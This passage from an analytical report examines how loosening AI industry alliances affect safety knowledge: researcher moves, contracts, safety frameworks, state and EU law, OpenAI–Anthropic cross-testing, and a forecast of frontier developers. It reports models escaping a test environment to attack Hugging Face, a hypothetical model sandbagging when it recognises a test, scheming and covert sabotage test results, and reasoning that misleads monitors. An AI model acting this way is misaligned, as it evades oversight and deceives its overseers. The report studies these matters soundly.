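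Their reasons resemble those of the engineers who founded Conner. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained when he left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever founded a new company, and Leike joined Anthropic.

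| Person | Earlier role | Later move |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment at OpenAI | Anthropic, 2024 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work | Anthropic, August 2024; Thinking Machines, February 2025 |
| Lilian Weng | Safety lead at OpenAI | Left in November 2024, then joined Thinking Machines |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | Head of preparedness at OpenAI, February 2026 |

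Leike took his research with him to Anthropic. He announced that his new team would study, among other things, how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, a subject his OpenAI team had published on months earlier. It is much less clear whether his working norms changed anything at Anthropic, because the company already took such research seriously.

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months, which is long enough to explain a method but probably too short to change what colleagues expect of each other. Schulman and Weng both joined Thinking Machines, a young company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Its routines were still forming, so they could shape its habits more easily than those of an established company. But Schulman had already worked at two rivals, and law firms with more than one parent firm appeared to fail more often than those with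 one. That result is uncertain because only 19 firms had several parents, but founders with different habits have to agree on which to keep.

People also return to companies they left. In January 2026, Thinking Machines co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and early team member Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). They could tell OpenAI how a newer company works, though nothing suggests that they moved for safety reasons.

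Others leave without joining a rival. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards. People who leave this way may influence voters and lawmakers, but they don't take their testing experience to another developer.

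### What contracts can hold back

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or founding a competitor after they leave. Since 2024, state law has also covered clauses signed elsewhere. The main exception is for owners who sell their business. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days.

The older studies may apply less well where courts enforce non-competes. All the law firms were in California, where non-competes are generally void, and so were Seagate, Conner and several other disk drive makers. Elsewhere, fewer people may found spin-offs, and those who do may have to wait. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. After a year away, a researcher would still have good judgement but might be several generations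 of models behind.

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law still apply in California. A researcher who has learned to write good biology tests can write new ones for a rival, but cannot bring the old employer's private questions. The law therefore restricts codified knowledge but lets people take their tacit knowledge with them.

Non-disparagement clauses forbid people from criticising a former employer. Someone bound by one could run a safety test at a new company but could not tell the public that the old company had skipped it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign such a clause or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the clauses. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms.

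Current employees also need to know what they may share. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

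The three researchers believe they lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's short-term interests, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what they shared. Either way, colleagues who are unsure of the rules may now say less to people at other companies. When an AI alliance loosens, it often loses its formal channels and so depends more on such conversations.

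### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

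The two sides disagree more about how to describe the change than about the facts. The Financial Times said OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, which OpenAI does not dispute. Sharing the work was not entirely new. In April 2025, after the team's second head in less than a year had moved to another job, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. Scandinaro, who took over in February 2026, led the team for about five months and now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

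A company can disperse a team without losing its knowledge. The test files remain, most of the people still work there, and a biology tester puzzled by an old result can ask the colleague who produced it. If those people leave for a rival, a contract may forbid that conversation. Recovery is harder still when nobody continues the work anywhere. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, found that disk drive makers copying another firm's knowledge relied heavily on that firm as a working example, which they lost once it left the industry.

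Spreading safety staff across teams can even help, because people who work beside a model's developers can spot a danger early, while a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the reorganisation would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety and model development, according to Calcalist. OpenAI had also promised closer integration of research, products and safety in December 2020, when it announced Amodei's departure.

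But separate teams can miss problems that a single team would notice. If cybersecurity testers discover that a model deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test, but don't tell the biology testers, the biology testers may trust a low score that the model has faked. Reporting to the same head of safety should reduce this risk, provided she hears about the discovery and has time to compare the results.

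Dispersing safety staff can also lead to a loss of knowledge if some of them then resign. OpenAI moved its safety work into research in July 2026, just as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the internal group that advises on model safety, also left that month (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). Their departures leave the new team leaders with fewer people to ask about past decisions.

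A team that mainly upholds a norm may lose more by being dispersed than a team that runs tests. In early 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity, and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. They presumably still believed in the mission, but reminding others of it was no longer their shared job.

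OpenAI can still delay a model. The Next Web reported that in early August the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical level. OpenAI also said that month that it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has not said who decided on the slowdown, so it is unclear whether the dispersed staff played a part. A public crisis also makes a delay easier to justify than a worrying test result that only employees have seen.

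### Selection or influence?

People who care about safety may choose employers who already agree with them. If so, a company can become more careful through hiring, without anyone changing their mind.

Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers. At the first, 60 would support delaying a release after a bad test, and at the second, 30 would. Ten of those 30 then move to the first company. Support for a delay rises from 60% to about 64% at the first company and falls from 30% to about 22% at the second. The move leaves the total number of supporters unchanged but reduces the number at the company that needed them most.

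The remaining 20 may also find it harder to speak up. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority at a company and people's incentives shape which opinions seem reasonable there. Departures could therefore weaken a norm by more than the loss of the people who leave.

Selection probably explains much of the movement towards Anthropic, as people already worried about AI risk choose to work there. Joe Carlsmith had already led research on the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, before he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). But the match between staff and company is imperfect, as Coxon's resignation shows. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

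The older studies have the same problem. The best disk drive makers may have hired the best engineers, who would have founded good companies wherever they had worked before, so part of what looks like inheritance could be talent. The law firm data are a little more convincing about habits, because preferring the parent firm's ratio of junior lawyers to partners is not an obvious sign of ability. But lawyers might also choose firms that suit their existing preferences.

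Anthropic also hopes to influence rivals without any staff moving to them. Amodei has described a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good safety practices because customers and staff expect them. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reported that the researcher, Shaya Zarkesh, had argued in a letter to old colleagues that this may achieve little unless the companies trust and talk to each other. Employees who have worked at two rival companies could build some of that trust, unless their old colleagues resent them for leaving.

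Scandinaro's move is a better test of influence than Leike's, because Scandinaro left a company founded around safety for one that had just lost many of its safety staff. But he had little time, five months, to change a large organisation, and OpenAI had set its threshold for dangerous hacking abilities before he arrived. The August slowdown could therefore have followed from rules OpenAI already had. Better evidence of his influence would be a practice that OpenAI lacked before February 2026, adopted while he was in charge and kept after he changed jobs. OpenAI has not publicly identified one.

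## What rivals still share: published frameworks, legal duties and joint tests

Companies can learn about safety from rivals without hiring their staff. They can read each other's safety frameworks, exchange warnings and test each other's models. None of this requires an alliance, so it can continue after one loosens.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of these 20 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks.

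| What the framework contains | Number of frameworks, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models, oversight of the policy, and plans to update it | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
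| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Alliances do not explain this pattern well. Amazon had backed Anthropic since 2023, but Amazon's framework lacked the conditions for stopping development that Anthropic's contained. Meta had no comparable alliance with Anthropic or OpenAI, yet its framework contained everything in the table. A company writing a framework can copy from its rivals' public documents or use METR's example drafts.

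Similarly worded frameworks can differ in important ways. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because each new model may add only a little to the one before. Suppose a novice had a 2% chance of success with the old tools, and each of five successive models added two percentage points. Each model would look harmless compared with the one before it, but with the fifth, the novice's chance would be 12%.

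Some frameworks differ more obviously. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most others use descriptions of what a model can do. Cohere's framework covers malware and discrimination rather than focusing on catastrophes. Some of METR's counts may also be out of date, because Anthropic and Microsoft have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison.

### Has practice followed the wording?

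OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. The company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached a critical threshold, and its unreleased model Astra had reached the one for hacking. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at the time.

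Anthropic has carried out some duties before its policy required them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act against human interests in ways that later led to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. In 2026 Anthropic also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its AI agents, and the employee found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

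Other developers may have learned from these reports. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Anthropic noted in a November footnote that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment that summer. Anthropic had been publishing risk reports for months by then, so OpenAI might have copied the practice, but its models also escaped a test environment in July, which would have been reason enough to start.

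Outside reviews are also only as good as the reviewers' methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are using outside evaluators more, but that many questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. METR depends on developers for access to their models and the computing credits it uses in research.

At other companies, the link between what frameworks say and what companies do is weaker or harder to see. Microsoft's framework calls for tests of dangerous abilities in sufficiently capable models, but its report on MAI-Thinking-1 included none. Eight of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so a year and a half later. A company can easily copy a rival's thresholds, but it also needs skilled testers to tell when a model has crossed one.

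### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Most of the duties in the two state laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
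| Safety framework | The developer must publish it and follow it | The developer must publish it and follow it | The developer sends it to the EU's AI Office and may have to publish a summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | An office in the state's financial regulator | The AI Office |

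None of these rules requires a developer to teach a partner how to test models. The closest is the AI Act's requirement that developers give companies that build products on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. The documentation would help a cloud company that sells its partner's model, but the requirement does not entitle the company to private test questions or to the developer's help in using them. A cloud company that switches to its own models would no longer need or receive the documentation.

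Incident reports do not reach partners automatically either. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, they typically go from industry to an authority. California's emergency services office will publish annual summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymous and combine many incidents. An AI developer will learn from them only that somebody had a certain kind of problem, whereas a drug company can look up cases from a former partner's patients in the EU's database.

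The laws may matter more when a partner becomes a rival. A cloud company that only resells a model has few duties under the state laws, but if it trains a large enough model of its own, it must write a framework and report its incidents, whether or not it learned anything from its partner. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was probably too small to meet the state threshold.

The EU Code probably also explains why Microsoft and OpenAI both now cover loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are two of the four dangers every signatory must assess; the others are weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework three months before OpenAI published a separate document covering them for California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

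### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, although they had no alliance. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but left out o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with that model, according to VentureBeat.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these might have stopped a harmful answer before testers could see whether the model itself would refuse. The main results come from OpenAI (2025), except for the last two rows, which are based on accounts by Techzine (2025) and VentureBeat.

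| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Following the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the others |
| Jailbreaks, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
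| Difficult factual questions without web browsing | Claude declined to answer up to 70%, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up |
| Scheming, such as deceiving the user | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least |
| Helping with misuse, such as making drugs or weapons | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help than o3, and the Claude models were more cautious |
| Sabotaging a task without being noticed | The Claude models succeeded more often |

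These results do not rank the companies fairly. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI tested Claude with difficult conversations that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI also knew its own models better and warned readers against sweeping conclusions.

OpenAI also found a fault in its own tests. When staff checked how an automatic grader had marked the jailbreak answers, they saw that it often mistook a polite change of subject for a harmful answer. Claude changed the subject more often than OpenAI's reasoning models did, and OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between their results. A company that tests only its own models can easily miss such a fault, because it designs the grader around the way those models refuse.

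Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, such as flattery and cooperation with misuse. But some covered situations that OpenAI didn't usually test, including whether a model would report wrongdoing. OpenAI could see from these what else to test for. It would have learned less about how Anthropic's researchers came up with the situations or decided which answers were worrying.

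OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exercise, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close. Earlier that year, they had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially released models and promise not to keep each other's data, according to a summary of the report in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) noted that the companies then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

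### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Companies can also share findings without publishing them, through the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both partners in each of the four main AI alliances belong to the Forum, so they could still exchange warnings there if they stopped working together.

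All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to break into a developer's systems) and abilities that could cause large-scale harm (such as helping to build weapons). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement as voluntary, narrow and restricted to members. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped Anthropic and OpenAI tell researchers at other companies about jailbreaks and misuse that the two companies were about to describe publicly.

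The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. They have also used it to develop test data and guidance for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. An alliance might produce the same things, but only for two companies.

It is hard to tell how much difference this made. The Forum does not say how many warnings members have shared or give an example of a fault that a member fixed because of one, and it has an interest in showing that the agreement works. The agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it, as a critic complains in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Since sharing is voluntary, a member could take every warning and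 offer few of its own, much as players in the five-firm experiment could collect a bonus without giving anything.

In the clearest reported use of the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. This was happening in April 2026, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The sharing protects the companies' business as well as the public. All three gain when any of them catches a copier, and none has to reveal how it trained its own model. The theory of common benefits predicts that rivals would share this kind of information first. It is much less certain that they would share an embarrassing test result.

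### Trade secrets, liability and antitrust

Ehsan argues that a rival with special access to a model could learn its weaknesses and train a cheaper model on its answers. The abandoned deal would have dealt with this by excluding unreleased models and forbidding the companies to keep data. But excluding unreleased models also means that a rival may find a dangerous fault only when millions of people are already using the model.

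According to Techzine, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the 2025 tests in a dispute over the terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

A warning can also create legal risk. If a rival reports a danger in writing and the developer releases the model anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because a company can avoid creating this evidence by staying out, and that a rule covering every company would remove that advantage. The liability makes joint tests harder to start, but it would also make them more valuable because developers would find warnings harder to ignore. Independent evaluators could run the tests instead, which would keep the results from competitors but not remove the written record.

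Antitrust law is another worry because it restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

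OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and compared the work to cooperation between airlines. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a Senate bill that would protect companies when they share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, or Chinese attempts to steal data.

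Amodei and Lehane could both be right. An agreement to release fewer or later models limits what customers can buy, and companies run the greatest legal risk if they jointly decide to wait. Facts about a danger, such as a jailbreak warning, are the safest to share because they don't limit customers' choices. The Forum's lawyers took the same approach when they kept its agreement narrow. However, Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protections, which suggests that legal uncertainty still discourages some sharing.

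### Two disclosures in 2026

OpenAI announced new safeguards for training in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The teams must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection. OpenAI also isolated its test environments better and extended monitoring beyond the riskiest work.

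A rival can copy these time limits quickly, but the rule works only if staff can recognise a false alarm within half an hour, which takes practice. OpenAI also said the safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training. That may discourage copying, because a rival without the safeguards could do 20% more of that training with the same computers. When OpenAI announced the safeguards, it had not released a full technical account of the incident, so other developers could not judge whether the new rules would have prevented it.

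Rivals' published research can improve such safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic's researchers and others have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic revealed much less in their December statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Anthropic (2026) says the companies will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both are moving their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by mid-2027. Ma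 (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls the joint statement rare.

Other developers learned from it that advanced models can find such weaknesses, and that they should test their own models for this ability and replace vulnerable systems quickly. They did not learn how to run the test. The theory predicts that rivals will share in this way, publishing a general warning but withholding their methods. Here secrecy also protects the public, because a detailed account would help attackers.

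The two companies made their discoveries separately, so the statement is not evidence that either learned from the other. They may have compared methods in private, but they have not said so. Their separate discoveries suggest that a developer with strong models and good researchers can find some dangers without a partner, but one with weaker models or no cryptographers would depend on the warning.

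### What an alliance still does better

Former partners can still learn much of what they once exchanged in documents by reading each other's published frameworks and research, and the Forum can pass on some private findings. Tacit skill is harder to share this way. In the 2025 exercise, each company mainly ran its own tests and then published the results. Researchers could discuss the results, but that teaches less tacit skill than working in the other company's team for months.

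Outside evaluators may carry some of this skill between rivals. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff have seen how several developers work. Someone who has spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring would have a better idea of where to find them at OpenAI. They could use that experience even though confidentiality would stop them from describing what they had found.

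A new safety standards body could keep shared knowledge up to date. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning one and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It might play the role that SEMI played for chip factories, where safety guidelines outlived the research alliance that had contributed to them. But the three companies planned to run it without government oversight. They also compete with each other much more directly than SEMI's equipment makers compete with the chipmakers they supply.

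None of these arrangements lets one company delay another's release. A Forum member can warn a former partner that its model is dangerous, but the former partner can still release it. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board was supposed to have more influence, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it in India. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, including any promise to stop a release. But each developer writes its own framework, so the law also gives it a reason to promise less.

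## How many frontier developers there may be, and what that does to safety

Since no company can delay a rival's release, safety depends partly on how many companies are building the strongest models. A loosening alliance can increase that number by turning a partner into a competitor, or reduce it by cutting a developer off from money and computing power it cannot replace.

### Counting today's developers

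Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. We can estimate how far behind a developer is by finding when a public model first scored at least as high as its best model. On 13 August 2026, for example, Google's best model scored 157.1. OpenAI had passed that score on 5 March, so Google was a little over five months behind.

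August is a useful date because Epoch AI's list of scores ends there and covers most large developers. The evidence for December is more scattered. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's newest model beside it at the top of the index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166, the same score as Claude Fable 5.1.

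*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) adds two more developers and covers models that anyone can download and run. Raschka also looks for the first public model to reach a given score, but uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Developer | Months behind on 13 August 2026 | Months behind on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.1 | About 0 |
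| Google | 5.3 | 3.1 or less |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Alibaba | 5.3 | At most 9 |
| SpaceXAI, Meta and DeepSeek | 6.2 | At most 10 |
| Z.ai | 8.8 | At most 12.6 |
| Thinking Machines | 10.2 | At most 14 |
| Amazon | No recent score | 5.9 |
| Microsoft | No recent score | Perhaps 16 |

"At most" marks developers whose latest score in Epoch AI's list is from the summer. Any stronger model they have released since would shorten the delay.

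| Cut-off | Frontier developers in August | Frontier developers in December |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 | At least 2, probably 3 |
| Six months | 5 | At least 5 |
| Twelve months | 10 | At least 9 |

Several of these cases depend on a few days. In August, SpaceXAI, Meta and DeepSeek missed the six-month cut-off by eight days, so counting developers "about" six months behind would have given eight rather than five. On 5 December, Gemini 4 Argon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro each missed the three-month cut-off by four days, and Amazon's Ergo model met the six-month cut-off with four days to spare. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls an impressive improvement, though still overrated. Google is therefore probably within three months.

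Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon were clearly within six months in December. Alibaba, SpaceXAI, Meta and DeepSeek may have been too, since all four were close in August. If two of those four were, there are seven frontier developers, the starting point for the forecast below.

### Where Amazon and Microsoft stand

Amazon has caught up quickly. Its Nova Pro model was almost 21 months behind when it appeared in December 2024. Two years later, its Ergo model matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June 2026. That made Amazon a frontier developer, though only barely, while it was still backing Anthropic and OpenAI. We cannot tell from its scores how much it learned from either of them.

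Microsoft is harder to classify. Its latest model in Epoch AI's list, Phi-4 from December 2024, was only three months behind at the time, though few people would have called Microsoft a frontier developer then. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, and a small model trained this way can do better on benchmarks than in everyday use.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 73.5% on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified, just below the 74.5% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored in August 2025. On that test, Microsoft was about ten months behind in June 2026 and would be 16 months behind now. One test is weak evidence, and Microsoft has released newer models since, so the actual lag could be much shorter.

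### How the measure changes the count

The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, Google's eight-point gap in the autumn could count as seven months rather than three, which would put Google outside the six-month cut-off. The two estimates differ because Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the trend. For questions about safety, it is better to measure the gap from when the first model reached a given score, because that is how long the world has already had to deal with models that strong.

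Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's best model in August ran from 155.2 to 159.6. Google would have been more than six months behind at the bottom of that range and less than four months behind at the top.

Changing the tests can also greatly change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI also warns that makers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, Moonshot and Amazon may be further behind than they appear.

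The ranking of developers is different again when people vote on which of two answers they prefer. In ratings from March 2026 based on such votes, reported by Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic led with 1,503. xAI came second, ahead of Google and OpenAI, and DeepSeek had 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

A count relative to the leader also doesn't show how many developers have passed a fixed level of ability, which may matter more for safety. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) found that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. A model can also be dangerous even if it trails the leader. Z.ai may fall outside the six-month cut-off, but in an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, its GLM-5.3 broke into six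 recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help.

### Four ways loosening can change the count

A partner can become a frontier developer, as Amazon has. Among the other large backers and suppliers, Microsoft and Nvidia are the most likely to do the same, because both already train models and have plenty of money and chips. Nvidia has further to go, since its Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14 months behind when it appeared in June. Amazon went from 21 months behind to six in two years, so a gain that large within three years is clearly possible. But these companies can also earn money from other developers' models, and may never want to spend enough to become frontier developers themselves.

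Staff who leave a frontier developer can found a new one. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever's company and Thinking Machines, but only Anthropic has clearly reached the frontier. A one-in-three success rate would be too optimistic for new spin-offs, because training a leading model costs far more than it did in 2021. The forecast includes Sutskever's company and Thinking Machines, and assumes that people who leave frontier developers will found another three serious contenders by the end of 2029.

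A developer can also lose its funding or computing power. The most exposed are OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, whose major investors include Alibaba. According to *Five Little Pigs*, from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic has agreed to buy nearly $45 billion of computing from SpaceX over three years, and also gets large amounts from Google and Amazon. All three suppliers sell models that compete with Claude, so they have a motive to cut Anthropic off. But they also earn a lot from Anthropic, and they are unlikely to all cut it off at once.

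Between successive recent chip generations, the number of manufacturers fell by anywhere from zero to 50%. Those companies left mostly for reasons unrelated to an alliance, so AI developers that lose a partner should leave at a lower rate.

Finally, former partners can find new partners. This usually leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged, as when OpenAI gained Amazon as a backer. The number falls only if a frontier developer merges with a competitor, or if a company stops training its own leading models and relies on a new partner's. Either could happen to OpenAI, Anthropic or Moonshot, and Amazon could decide that Ergo is not worth continuing.

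### A three-year forecast

The probabilities in this table are for each case, over the three years to the end of 2029.

| Route | Cases at risk | Low | Central | High | Expected change, using the central probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner becomes a frontier developer | 2 | 15% | 35% | 60% | +0.70 |
| Staff found a new frontier developer | 5 | 3% | 10% | 25% | +0.50 |
| A developer loses funding or computing power and drops out | 3 | 5% | 15% | 35% | −0.45 |
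| Former partners join others and one stops competing | 4 | 2% | 10% | 25% | −0.40 |
| All four routes | 14 | | | | +0.35 |

Loosening alliances should therefore leave the number of frontier developers almost unchanged, at about seven. Using the table's lowest estimates for entry and highest for exit, the expected number falls to 5.4. Using the highest for entry and lowest for exit, it rises to 9.2. Neither figure includes changes unrelated to alliances, such as Meta deciding to give up frontier development.

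The existing companies, their backers and most of their delays are data. All the probabilities are judgements, as are the three future spin-offs and the assumption that two of the four uncertain developers belong in the starting count. Someone who thinks Microsoft is already close to the frontier would use a higher probability for the first route.

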